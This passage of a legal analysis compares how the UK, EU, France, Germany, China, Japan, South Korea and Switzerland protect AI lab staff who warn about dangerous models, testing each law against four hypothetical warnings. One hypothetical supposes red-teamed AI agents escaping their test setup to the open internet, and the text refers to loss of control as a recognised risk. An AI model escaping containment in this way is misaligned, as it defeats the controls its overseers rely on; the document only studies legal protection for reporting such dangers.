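An AI law could create a regulator and duties whose breach staff could report. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", ThePrint reported. But the legislative programme announced on May 13, 2026 contained no standalone AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes a planned bill that would instead let companies test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

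### The four warnings in the United Kingdom

Suppose that the four employees work in London for a large frontier developer and do not handle classified information.

The **explosives warning** clearly concerns a danger to health or safety, and the tester could also argue that the model makes serious crimes likely. If the public safety agency is HSE, the tester is probably protected. If the agency is not on the list, the tester must meet the stricter conditions. They could argue that the danger was exceptionally serious because the model is already public, and that a confidential report to officials was a reasonable way to raise it.

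In the **cut-testing warning**, the engineer chose the easiest recipient. As in New York, though, the engineer would need evidence of danger beyond the missing test. A contract that promised the test to a customer would also help, because section 43B covers contractual duties as well as statutory ones.

The red-teamer who gives the **open-internet warning** has a better claim in the UK than in California. A routine report to a manager is enough, and the red-teamer does not have to predict 50 injuries. They must reasonably believe that the escapes are likely to endanger someone, or that the company is breaching its duty to protect the public. The Science Museum case supports the breach-of-duty argument, because the court did not require proof that the bacteria had reached anyone. As in New York, the report should explain how the agents could hurt people.

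The **broken-framework warning** fits easily within section 43B if SB 53 binds the company, because a breach of Californian law counts. But Britain has no AI regulator to receive it. A compliance officer who goes straight to the AI Security Institute must show a reasonable fear that the company would retaliate or hide evidence, or show that the failure was exceptionally serious. An officer who told a manager first would not have to show any of these, but would still have to show that going to the institute was reasonable. The officer could instead go to HSE or an MP, but only if the missing tests or controls also created a danger that HSE's entry on the list could cover.

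## The European Union: the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union has an AI regulator that takes reports from staff. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has also protected people who report a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. This protection is violation-based, so a worker must connect a danger to a rule. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are broad enough that staff at a frontier developer can often do so.

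### What the directive covers

The European Union protects whistleblowers through *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law and may exceed. A worker generally cannot sue a private employer under the directive itself, so an employee in Paris relies on French law and one in Berlin on German law.

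The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, transport, the environment, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. A danger to public health is covered only if it involves a breach of one of the EU laws listed for that area.

A "breach" can be an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. Suppose a company splits one large training run between two nominally separate models so that neither reaches the size at which extra safety duties begin. An engineer could report this even if the split turned out to be technically legal.

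Workers can also report attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that are "very likely to occur". An evaluator who learns that managers will release a model without the required safeguards can report this before the release. But a general worry that the company will one day skip required safeguards probably does not meet the "very likely" standard.

To be protected, the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They keep their protection even if both beliefs turn out to be wrong.

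### Who is covered

The directive protects more of the people who test AI models than the American and British laws do. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. An academic who tests a model without pay could plausibly count as a volunteer.

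The ban on retaliation also protects colleagues and relatives, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. It expressly covers ending a contract for services early. If a lab dropped a small testing firm because one of its testers had gone to a regulator, both the tester and the firm could have a claim. The directive does not mention cutting off a tester's access to a model, but it defines retaliation as any work-related act or omission that causes unjustified harm, which probably covers it.

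### Channels, deadlines and going public

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report, then three months to tell the worker what they are doing about it. National authorities must run external channels with similar deadlines, but can extend the three months to six in justified cases. Member states should encourage workers to report internally first, but workers may go straight to an authority, which New York law often does not allow.

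It is unclear whether an ordinary email to a manager counts as an internal report. The directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, but its conditions for protection refer to the official channels. Safety testers often report problems to managers, so their protection may depend on how national courts interpret the directive.

An outside evaluator is not an official channel either, unless the company has appointed it to run one. Messages like those between OpenAI's dismissed researchers and METR would probably be no better protected in the EU than in California.

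The directive protects some people who go public, which none of the American AI laws clearly does. Ordinarily, the worker must first have reported to an authority, whether or not they also reported internally, and the authority must have failed to take appropriate action in time. A worker who reported to an authority on October 1, 2026 might have to wait until early January to go public, or until April if the authority could justify taking six months. Koivula and Koch, in an overview of the directive and the AI Act, suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough, but the directive's text requires a report to an authority.

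A worker can skip this wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. Even in an emergency, the worker must still be revealing a breach.

### Proof and contracts

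In California, an employee has to prove that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Under the directive, the worker only has to prove that they made the report and suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

This would have helped the compliance officer who went to California's Attorney General and was then dismissed over an old email containing test logs. In the EU, the officer would not need to show that a vice-president had ordered the search that found the email. The company could still argue that the email justified dismissal. The directive does not specify what happens when an employer had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one.

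An NDA does not stop workers from disclosing information if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless they committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking. Workers cannot sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not stop a former employee from making a protected report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. That went further than the directive requires, because the directive does not stop a company from using such a clause against criticism that reveals no breach.

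Member states must provide interim relief and full compensation, which should in principle include lost equity. They decide the details, such as how a court values the shares.

### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It took effect on August 2, 2026, with most of the Act's enforcement provisions.

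In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify its digital rules. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date. But the omnibus postponed the main rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. An employee who reports today that a hiring tool falls short of those rules may not yet be reporting a breach.

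The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

When the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, it added that law to the directive's list of covered legislation. It did not add the AI Act, relying instead on that Act's Article 87. An employer could therefore argue that a national whistleblower law with its own list does not cover the AI Act until the national parliament adds it. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state. But Koivula and Koch warn that some countries might be slow to adapt their laws. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found that several countries' laws covered too little and protected people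 too weakly.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened its channel on November 24, 2025. The channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or certain AI systems, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and decide within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

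AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the AI Office's channel the world's first for AI specialists. Three designated staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with anyone else. People outside the EU can also use the channel, but doing so would not give a Californian employee protection from retaliation under EU law. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel, so it is not a neutral judge, and it acknowledges that it could not verify the safeguards in practice.

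For the first eight months, users had little protection if their employer identified them. Pingen describes confidentiality as the primary safeguard in that period. Users could claim protection from retaliation only if their report also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. AIWI argued that the whole AI Act is product safety law, so breaches of it were covered from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Article 87, which would then have added very little.

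Some of those early users may still be unprotected. Protection under the directive depends on what the worker could reasonably believe at the time of the report. Someone who reported a breach of only the AI Act in May 2026 and lost their job in September may struggle to show that the report was within the directive's scope. Repeating the report after August 2 would have been safer.

Reports to the AI Office now qualify on the same terms as reports to a national authority. The office can also act on them, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company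 with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

### How safety failures become breaches

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This means, roughly, a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, its developer must:

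- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed in any of these duties can report a breach without having to predict 50 injuries. A vague company framework matters less than in California, because EU law itself requires adequate testing and mitigation. But an employer can dispute what counts as "adequate" or "state of the art", because both are matters of judgement.

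The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, makes these duties more concrete. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies by other means.

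Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kodama and Chen also describe deadlines for first incident reports, which run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A company that doesn't follow the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because it may comply in another way. But an employee who can point to a missed deadline or a five-day evaluation has a much better basis for a reasonable belief than one who only thinks the testing was poor.

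### What the Code says about staff who raise concerns

The Code deals with whistleblowers in Measure 8.3, on "healthy risk culture". The measure mentions telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, letting staff challenge decisions about risk, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information "about systemic risks stemming from their models", if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

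This protection is danger-based because the information only has to concern a risk. A tester could report a systemic risk without deciding whether the company had broken the AI Act. Kodama and Chen treat the passage as a commitment by the signatories. But the Future of Life Institute describes the annual notice as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, which suggests that the items in Measure 8.3 are less binding than a commitment.

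The Code gives a dismissed employee no clear right to sue. The AI Office monitors whether signatories follow it and could take retaliation into account when judging a company's risk management. An employee could also cite the passage in an employment case as evidence of what the company had agreed was proper conduct.

### What stays outside

*Models used only inside the company* are the most uncertain case. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, and using a model for its own research does not obviously mean a company has done so. The Act also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. But its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Staff could cite this to argue that the duties cover internal models, although a preamble cannot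 override the articles. Koivula and Koch conclude that it is unclear whether someone who reported a risk arising only from internal use would be protected.

*Research and testing before release* are also excluded, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that companies must notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission treats work on a model before and after release as one lifecycle. If the company intends to sell the model, an employee can probably report unsafe development, or at least that the coming release is very likely to be a breach. If the company abandons the model or never meant to sell it,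 the employee has a much weaker case.

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that also has civilian customers stays covered for its civilian uses. The Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information intact, so an employee who learns of a danger from classified material has to use whatever authorised channel exists.

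*Dangers that the company has assessed and accepted* may be the largest gap. The Code's first commitment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is to adopt a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a release should go ahead only when every such risk is acceptable. The developer makes many of the judgements about what is acceptable.

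Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help people make a nerve agent. The company documents the finding, adds a filter, tests it and decides the remaining risk is acceptable. If the evaluator knows the company ignored tests in which the filter failed, she can report a breach of the duty to assess and mitigate the risk. If she has seen the same evidence as her managers but thinks they are accepting too much risk, the directive may not protect her. British law would be more likely to protect her because it has a separate category for dangers to health.

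### France protects reports of danger

French law fills much of this gap. The main statute, a 2016 law known as Sapin II, protects people who report a crime, a breach of French or EU law, or "a threat or harm to the general interest". Before 2022 the threat had to be serious, but parliament removed that requirement when it brought the directive into French law. The whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct payment.

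This matters most to staff of Mistral, France's leading developer of general-purpose models, which is based in Paris. If a researcher there found that an unreleased model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the threat to the public would be sufficient grounds for a report. The researcher would not have to decide whether the AI Act covers research or whether training had passed 10²⁵ operations. In principle, the same grounds would apply even if managers had followed every rule and accepted the risk.

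People may interpret the phrase "general interest" differently, a weakness Terracol identified in such wording. A company could argue that the level of risk is acceptable and that a researcher who opposes it has a policy disagreement, not a warning. The company would find it much harder to dismiss a report of specific test results this way than a general fear about AI.

French law also protects non-profit groups that help whistleblowers, whereas the directive covers only individual helpers. An independent official, the Defender of Rights, can give an opinion on whether someone qualifies as a whistleblower and can direct reports to the right authority. Obstructing a report is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. But the law excludes national defence secrets, medical secrets and lawyers' confidential communications, so it would not protect a Mistral employee who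 disclosed classified details of work for the French military.

### Germany protects reports of listed breaches

Germany passed its Whistleblower Protection Act late, and the EU's Court of Justice later ordered it to pay €34 million for the delay. The act, which took effect in July 2023, covers all criminal offences, and breaches that carry an administrative fine if the rule broken protects life, health or workers' rights. It also covers breaches in other listed areas of law, including product safety and conformity, but has no general category for threats to the public.

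For reports of AI Act breaches, the safest basis for protection is an express entry for the Act in that list. Without one, an employee would have to rely on Article 87 directly, or argue that the Act is product safety law or that the duty breached protects life and health. These arguments are reasonable, but a safety researcher cannot be expected to assess them before reporting a concern.

The German act also defines a report narrowly, as one made to the company's designated internal reporting office or to an official external one, usually at the Federal Office of Justice. A warning to a manager may not count unless the manager works for the internal office. Someone who has already raised a problem with their team would do well to report it to the internal office too.

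Employees whose warning falls outside the act can still rely on ordinary employment law. German employers with more than ten workers generally need a justified reason to dismiss an employee of more than six months, and French employers need a "real and serious" reason. Courts in both countries must also respect the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Two cases show how that right can help. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in Berlin, lost her job after she reported her employer to prosecutors over understaffing in a home for elderly people. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that the German courts had failed to protect her freedom of expression. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the court ruled for an accounting firm employee who had given a journalist documents about companies' tax arrangements. It accepted that disclosing information of public interest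 can deserve protection even when the conduct revealed is legal.

A German evaluator who reported a danger that broke no law could invoke *Halet*. But judges weigh each case on factors such as who received the report, the public interest and the harm to the employer, so the evaluator could not know the result in advance.

### The trade secret exception

An employer may also sue a whistleblower for disclosing a trade secret. The Whistleblower Directive rules this out if the disclosure was necessary to reveal a covered breach. For other disclosures, the worker can rely on Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016.

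Article 5 requires courts to reject a trade secret claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Because it lists misconduct separately from illegal activity, it can cover conduct that breaks no law, unlike the US immunity, which requires a suspected violation of the law. It also doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it could protect someone who went to a journalist, although a court would probably ask whether publishing the secret served the public interest.

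Germany's version expressly includes "other misconduct", and the government, in its explanation of the law, gave the example of harmful working conditions abroad that are legal where they occur. Releasing a model despite strong evidence that it helps people carry out bombings might well be such misconduct. France's version refers to reprehensible behaviour and requires good faith.

The exception does not cover every danger. If managers tested a model carefully and made a defensible decision to release it, a court might find a risk but no misconduct. Article 5 is also only a defence to a trade secret claim, so a German evaluator could defeat the company's lawsuit and still lose the dismissal case.

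### The four warnings in the European Union

Suppose the four employees work in Paris or Berlin and give their warnings after August 2, 2026. Their company has signed the Code and sells a model with systemic risk in the EU.

The tester who gave the **explosives warning** has a good chance of protection in France, where the tester can report a threat to the general interest. In Germany, the report must concern a breach. Conventional explosives are not among the Code's four main risks, but the Act defines systemic risk more widely, so the tester could argue that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk. That argument would be difficult to make if the company had assessed the risk and accepted it. Reporting to a public safety agency is a problem in both countries because the agency may not be an official recipient. The directive requires authorities to forward misdirected reports, but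 it does not expressly protect the people who send them. The AI Office would be a safer choice for a suspected breach of the Act.

The **cut-testing warning** is stronger than in California or Britain because the missing test may itself be a breach. The company's promise was private, but Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If managers cut the evaluators' time from 20 business days to five, the engineer could cite the Code's recommendation. If they dropped an optional test from an otherwise thorough programme, there may be no breach, and a French engineer would have to show that the omission created a threat. The engineer's complaint to a senior executive may not count as a report in Germany, and in France the company could object that the engineer bypassed its official procedure.

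Protection for the **open-internet warning** is uncertain in both countries. The employer can argue that the Act excludes testing before release. The red-teamer can answer that the company must manage risks from development, that loss of control is one of the Code's four risks, and that agents which reach the open internet are no longer in a purely internal test. In France, the red-teamer can avoid this argument by showing that the escapes threaten the public. The routine report to a manager again weakens the red-teamer's position, especially in Germany, where the red-teamer should repeat the warning to the internal reporting office.

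The **broken-framework warning** is well protected if the compliance officer reported to the AI Office. Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly require a company to follow its published framework, and a breach of SB 53 is not a breach of EU law. But a company that skips its own tests and controls for severe risks has probably failed to assess or mitigate them under Article 55, and the officer needs only reasonable grounds to believe this. French law covers any breach of EU law, so the officer's position there is clear. In Germany, the employer could still dispute whether the national act covers the AI Act, but Article 87 gives the officer a stronger response for this warning than for the others.

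## Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore

None of these six countries has a general statute that protects private-sector staff who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. Japan and South Korea protect staff who report breaches of laws on an official list. China encourages people to report violations to the authorities, but an employee who does so has few rights against the employer. Switzerland, Canada and Singapore rely on court decisions, ordinary dismissal law and a few narrow statutes.

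### China

China hosts more frontier AI work than the other five countries, at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. As in the EU, staff there can often cite a rule that their company has broken. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban services from producing content that promotes terrorism or violence, along with much political content. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for research.

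China's generative AI measures let users complain to the relevant authorities. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let anyone, including an employee, report violations, and require the authorities to keep that person's details confidential. Neither law gives a dismissed employee a claim for reinstatement or compensation.

In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government departments to set up whistleblower systems that would reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. The inclusion of dangers is promising, but the instruction is addressed to officials, so a dismissed engineer cannot sue under it. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to punish workers who report safety problems, but legislators wrote it with mines, factories and building sites in mind, and it would be hard to apply to a model's outputs. Retaliating against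 people who report wrongdoing is a crime only for officials who abuse their power, so the offence doesn't cover a manager at a private lab.

Ordinary employment law gives staff in China more protection. An employer can dismiss someone only on a ground listed in the Labour Contract Law, and an employee who successfully challenges a dismissal can ask for the job back or for double the statutory severance. That severance is small for AI engineers because the formula counts monthly pay only up to three times the local average. A serious breach of company rules is one of the listed grounds, so a lab with a strict confidentiality policy could give the same kind of reason that OpenAI gave for its October 2026 dismissals.

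Staff in China face far greater legal risk if they report concerns to foreigners than to a Chinese regulator. Unlawfully giving a trade secret to a foreign organisation is a separate crime that carries up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The Counter-Espionage Law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data relating to "national security and interests", and the State Secrets Law adds penalties. An engineer in Hangzhou who wrote to the evaluator METR or the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model's test results could not know in advance whether the authorities would treat those results as a national security matter.

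There is very little evidence, especially in English, of how these laws affect AI staff in practice. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, that the team had passed off other companies' models as its own. Huawei had already denied copying a model from Alibaba. The dispute was about originality rather than safety, but the apparent insider preferred an anonymous post to a named complaint. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports to guard against leaks. Staff in that position have an obvious reason to avoid foreign evaluators.

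The tester who warned about explosives can probably report a breach of law if the company offers the model to the public in China and the model produces bomb-making instructions. A confidential report to a Chinese agency should also carry little risk under secrecy law. But the tester has no whistleblower claim after the dismissal, and would have to argue that the company had no lawful ground for it under the Labour Contract Law. The open-internet warning is harder to connect to a breach because the agents are still being tested. But the red-teamer told only a manager, so the company has little basis for alleging a breach of confidentiality, and it would still need a lawful ground for the dismissal.

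### Japan: protection by a list of laws

Japan has its own model developers, such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices in Tokyo. Unlike China, Japan has a whistleblower statute that covers workers in every industry. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), includes the amendments parliament passed in 2025.

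The Act protects reports of a "reportable fact" that has occurred or is about to occur. A reportable fact is a crime under one of the listed laws, conduct that carries a civil fine under one, or grounds for an official order ultimately backed by a penalty. The Act names seven laws, including the Penal Code and the Food Sanitation Act, and the cabinet adds the rest by order. Nara Prefecture's *通報対象となる法律一覧* (2026), a copy of the full list as of June 1, contains 509 laws. The list includes laws on nuclear reactors, chemical weapons, dry cleaning and beekeeping, but no AI law.

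Such a list can leave out a new technology, as it did with rockets. Japan passed its law on satellite launches in 2016. Suppose that a few years earlier an engineer at a rocket start-up had learned that the company planned a launch with a faulty self-destruct system. An older law on the list, such as the one on explosives, might have applied, but there was no launch law to break. A report of an unsafe launch could clearly qualify only after parliament had passed a law with penalties and the cabinet had added it to the list. The satellite law is now on the list, as is a 2024 law on competition in smartphone software.

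Japan's parliament passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Adding it to the list of laws covered by Japan's whistleblower protections would change almost nothing, because breaking it is neither a crime nor grounds for a fine.

The Act is more generous about who may receive a report. A worker who tells the employer only has to think that a breach has occurred or is about to. To tell an authority with power over the matter, the worker must either have reasonable grounds or submit a signed statement of the facts and the reasons for believing them. The worker may also tell anyone else who needs to know in order to prevent the breach or limit the harm, which could include a journalist. This requires reasonable grounds and one of six further conditions, such as an imminent danger to someone's life, or that 20 days have passed since a written report and the company has not said that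 it will investigate. The EU's equivalent wait is much longer, at three months. The recipient must not be someone likely to damage the company's competitive position, so a researcher at a rival lab would be a poor choice. A company can also name an outside recipient in advance, and could do so to protect staff who talk to an evaluator.

The 2025 amendments took effect on December 1, 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) describes the new official guidelines that accompany them. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) lists the main changes, which are substantial:

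- Freelancers are protected, which would help a self-employed model tester.
- If an employer dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of a report, a court must presume that the report was the reason. For reports made outside the company, the year starts when the employer learns of the report.
- A manager who dismisses or disciplines someone for a protected report can face up to six months in prison or a fine of ¥300,000. The company can face a fine of ¥30 million, or roughly $200,000.
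- Companies must not try to identify a whistleblower without justifiable grounds.
- Companies must not ask workers, without good reason, to agree not to report, and any such agreement is void.

Under the Act's transitional rules, the last of these voids only agreements made after the amendments took effect, so it does not cancel a promise of silence that a researcher signed in November 2026. Existing staff can still rely on another section, which stops a company from claiming damages for a protected report. The presumption covers only dismissal and formal discipline, so a tester whom the company moves to a dull job would have to prove that the report was the reason.

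Workers whose concern falls outside the list still have some protection. The Act preserves Japan's general rule that a dismissal without reasonable grounds is void. Japan's trade secret crimes also generally require an aim to gain improperly or harm the owner, which a sincere whistleblower does not have.

The Act probably does not protect the explosives warning. Japan's old penal law on explosives is on the list, but the company's own conduct has to be an offence. The Winny case shows how difficult that is to establish. Winny was a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and software illegally, and prosecutors charged its developer, Isamu Kaneko, with aiding them. The Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 2011. It held that someone who releases a general-purpose program aids a crime only if they know that a specific offence is about to happen, or know and accept that more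 than an exceptional few will probably use the program illegally. Hardly any chatbot users want to build a bomb, so the second condition is probably not met.

The red-teamer who gave the open-internet warning raised it with the employer, so the least demanding test of belief applies. Even so, the company has not clearly broken any listed law. The law against unauthorised computer access is listed and might help if agents had started logging in to other companies' systems, though an employer could answer that no person had intended it. For both employees, a claim under the general rule on unreasonable dismissals looks stronger.

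### South Korea: is the AI Basic Act on the list?

South Korean companies that train large models include LG, SK Telecom, Naver and Upstage. Shin & Kim's *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026) describes a legal research assistant for civil servants, launched in July, that runs partly on Korean models.

South Korea's general statute, the *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011), works much like Japan's. It covers conduct that harms public health and safety, the environment, consumers or fair competition, but only if the conduct also breaches a law listed in a table attached to the Act. Mokpo City's Korean-language summary, *『공익신고자 보호법』 주요 내용* (2012), explains that the breach must carry a criminal penalty or an administrative sanction, and that workers can report a breach that may be about to happen.

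The table grew from 180 laws in 2011 to 471 in 2023, according to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's official commentary, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). Most of that growth came in one step in November 2020, when the number rose from 284 to 467. Moon's *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled* links the change to the "Nth Room" case, in which criminals blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold the videos through Telegram chat rooms. The main law against sexual violence was not in the table until then. The Labor Standards Act, the basic law on working conditions, was added only in April 2021, according to an official Korean manual, *공익신고자 보호법 주요 개정사항*. Since legislators took ten years to add such an old law, AI staff have reason to check whether a new one is in the table.

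The AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) explains that the Act imposes transparency and safety duties on companies that provide high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, and that the government can issue corrective orders and fines. Unlike Japan's AI law, it therefore creates duties whose breach a whistleblower statute can cover. The Act could not have been among the 471 laws counted in the table in 2023, because parliament had not yet passed it, and it is unclear whether it has been added since. A Korean engineer should check the current table before reporting, because a breach of an unlisted law does not qualify, however serious it is.

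In 2021 the commission discussed replacing the table with a rule that would cover every illegal act. Moon, in *Public Interest Reports Expanded to 'All Illegal Acts'*, reports that the commission asked groups that support whistleblowers for their views. Such a rule would have automatically covered violations of the AI Basic Act, but it would not have protected people who report dangers that break no law.

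When a report does qualify, the protection is among the strongest anywhere. Workers can report to the company itself, a regulator, the police or the commission. Moon confirms in *Kwonikwi Distributes Corporate Guide for Public Interest Reporting* that reports to a company count. The press is not a listed recipient. Retaliation includes cutting off access to confidential information and unfairly investigating someone's work, both of which matter a good deal in an AI lab. It also includes ending a service contract, which could help an outside tester.

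South Korea's law presumes retaliation if a whistleblower suffers harm within two years of reporting, compared with 90 days in California. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission cites a Seoul High Court judgment that makes this presumption very hard to rebut. The employer must show a clear reason why it would have acted even without the report and the events surrounding it. An employer in a case like OpenAI's would struggle to meet that test if its leak investigation grew out of the same dispute as the warning.

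The procedure is less favorable to workers, because someone who reports to a regulator must apply separately to the commission for protection. This means more paperwork and disclosing their name to another office. *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 ‘혼자 버티는 구조’ 바꾼다* (정, 2026) describes a bill introduced in February to link the two steps. The statute already partly addresses the concern about names by allowing a lawyer to file the report by proxy while the worker stays anonymous.

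South Korea punishes trade secret theft with up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the secret goes abroad. Under the whistleblower act, a protected report does not breach a duty of confidentiality, so here too a whistleblower's protection depends on whether the company has breached a law in the table.

The tester in the explosives warning could argue that the company broke South Korea's law on firearms and explosives, which forbids anyone to post or spread instructions for making explosives online, because its public model produces such instructions. The company would reply that legislators were thinking of people who post instructions, and the tester would need to confirm that the law is listed in the table. The company may also have breached the AI Basic Act if it failed to manage the model's risks, but the tester would need to confirm that this Act is listed too. The red-teamer in the open-internet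 warning can rely only on the AI Basic Act, whose duties apply mainly to companies that provide AI to others. A routine report to a manager may also be in the wrong form, since the whistleblower statute calls for a written report with evidence. Both employees could still challenge their dismissal under ordinary labour law, which requires just cause at all but the smallest employers.

### Switzerland: tell the employer first

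Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research staff in Zurich, and two Swiss federal universities released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for the private sector. CMS's *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in Switzerland* explains that the rules come mainly from the Federal Supreme Court, which derives them from an employee's duty of loyalty.

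Under the duty of loyalty, an employee normally has to tell the employer first. If that fails and the matter is of public interest, the employee may go to the authorities, and may go public only if the authorities do nothing. This resembles New York's rule about telling a supervisor, but no statute lists the exceptions. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026) adds that courts weigh the interests case by case. A court could therefore protect a report of a danger that breaks no law, but the employee will not know whether the report is protected until the court rules. A Japanese court applying the list could not protect such a report.

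The remedy is also weak. A court can find that a dismissal punishing a legitimate report was "abusive", but the dismissal still stands, and the court can award at most six months' pay. On the median Anthropic pay that Ganz and Koch cite, the maximum would be about $279,000 if the court counted equity as pay, and about half that if it did not.

The government tried for years to put the courts' order of steps into a statute. Its explanation of the bill, *Message sur revision partielle code obligations*, argued that a statute would make results more predictable, although judges would keep some discretion. Parliament rejected the plan in 2020. According to Swissinfo's *Parliament dashes hopes of Swiss whistleblowers*, the left thought the bill did too little to protect staff from dismissal, and the right did not want to strengthen that protection. Staff may not have lost much. Zulauf (2019),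 in *Rejet de la loi sur le « whistleblowing »*, called the lower house's earlier vote against the bill a fiasco but no tragedy, because the bill would have protected whistleblowers no better than the courts already did.

A second attempt failed in 2024. A committee of the lower house voted it down 16 to 8, according to The Swiss Times' *National Council committee does not want a new whistleblower bill* (2024), and the full house then rejected it too. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that monitors its members' laws against foreign bribery, still calls a private-sector law essential in *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers* (2025). The OECD's concern is bribery, so a law written only to satisfy it might not mention dangerous products.

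Criminal law makes reporting outside the company even riskier. Under Article 162 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, someone who betrays a trade secret they have a duty to keep can face up to three years in prison if the owner files a complaint. According to Chambers' *How to Protect Trade Secrets in Employee Relationships and Court Proceedings*, prosecutors need not show that the disclosure caused damage.

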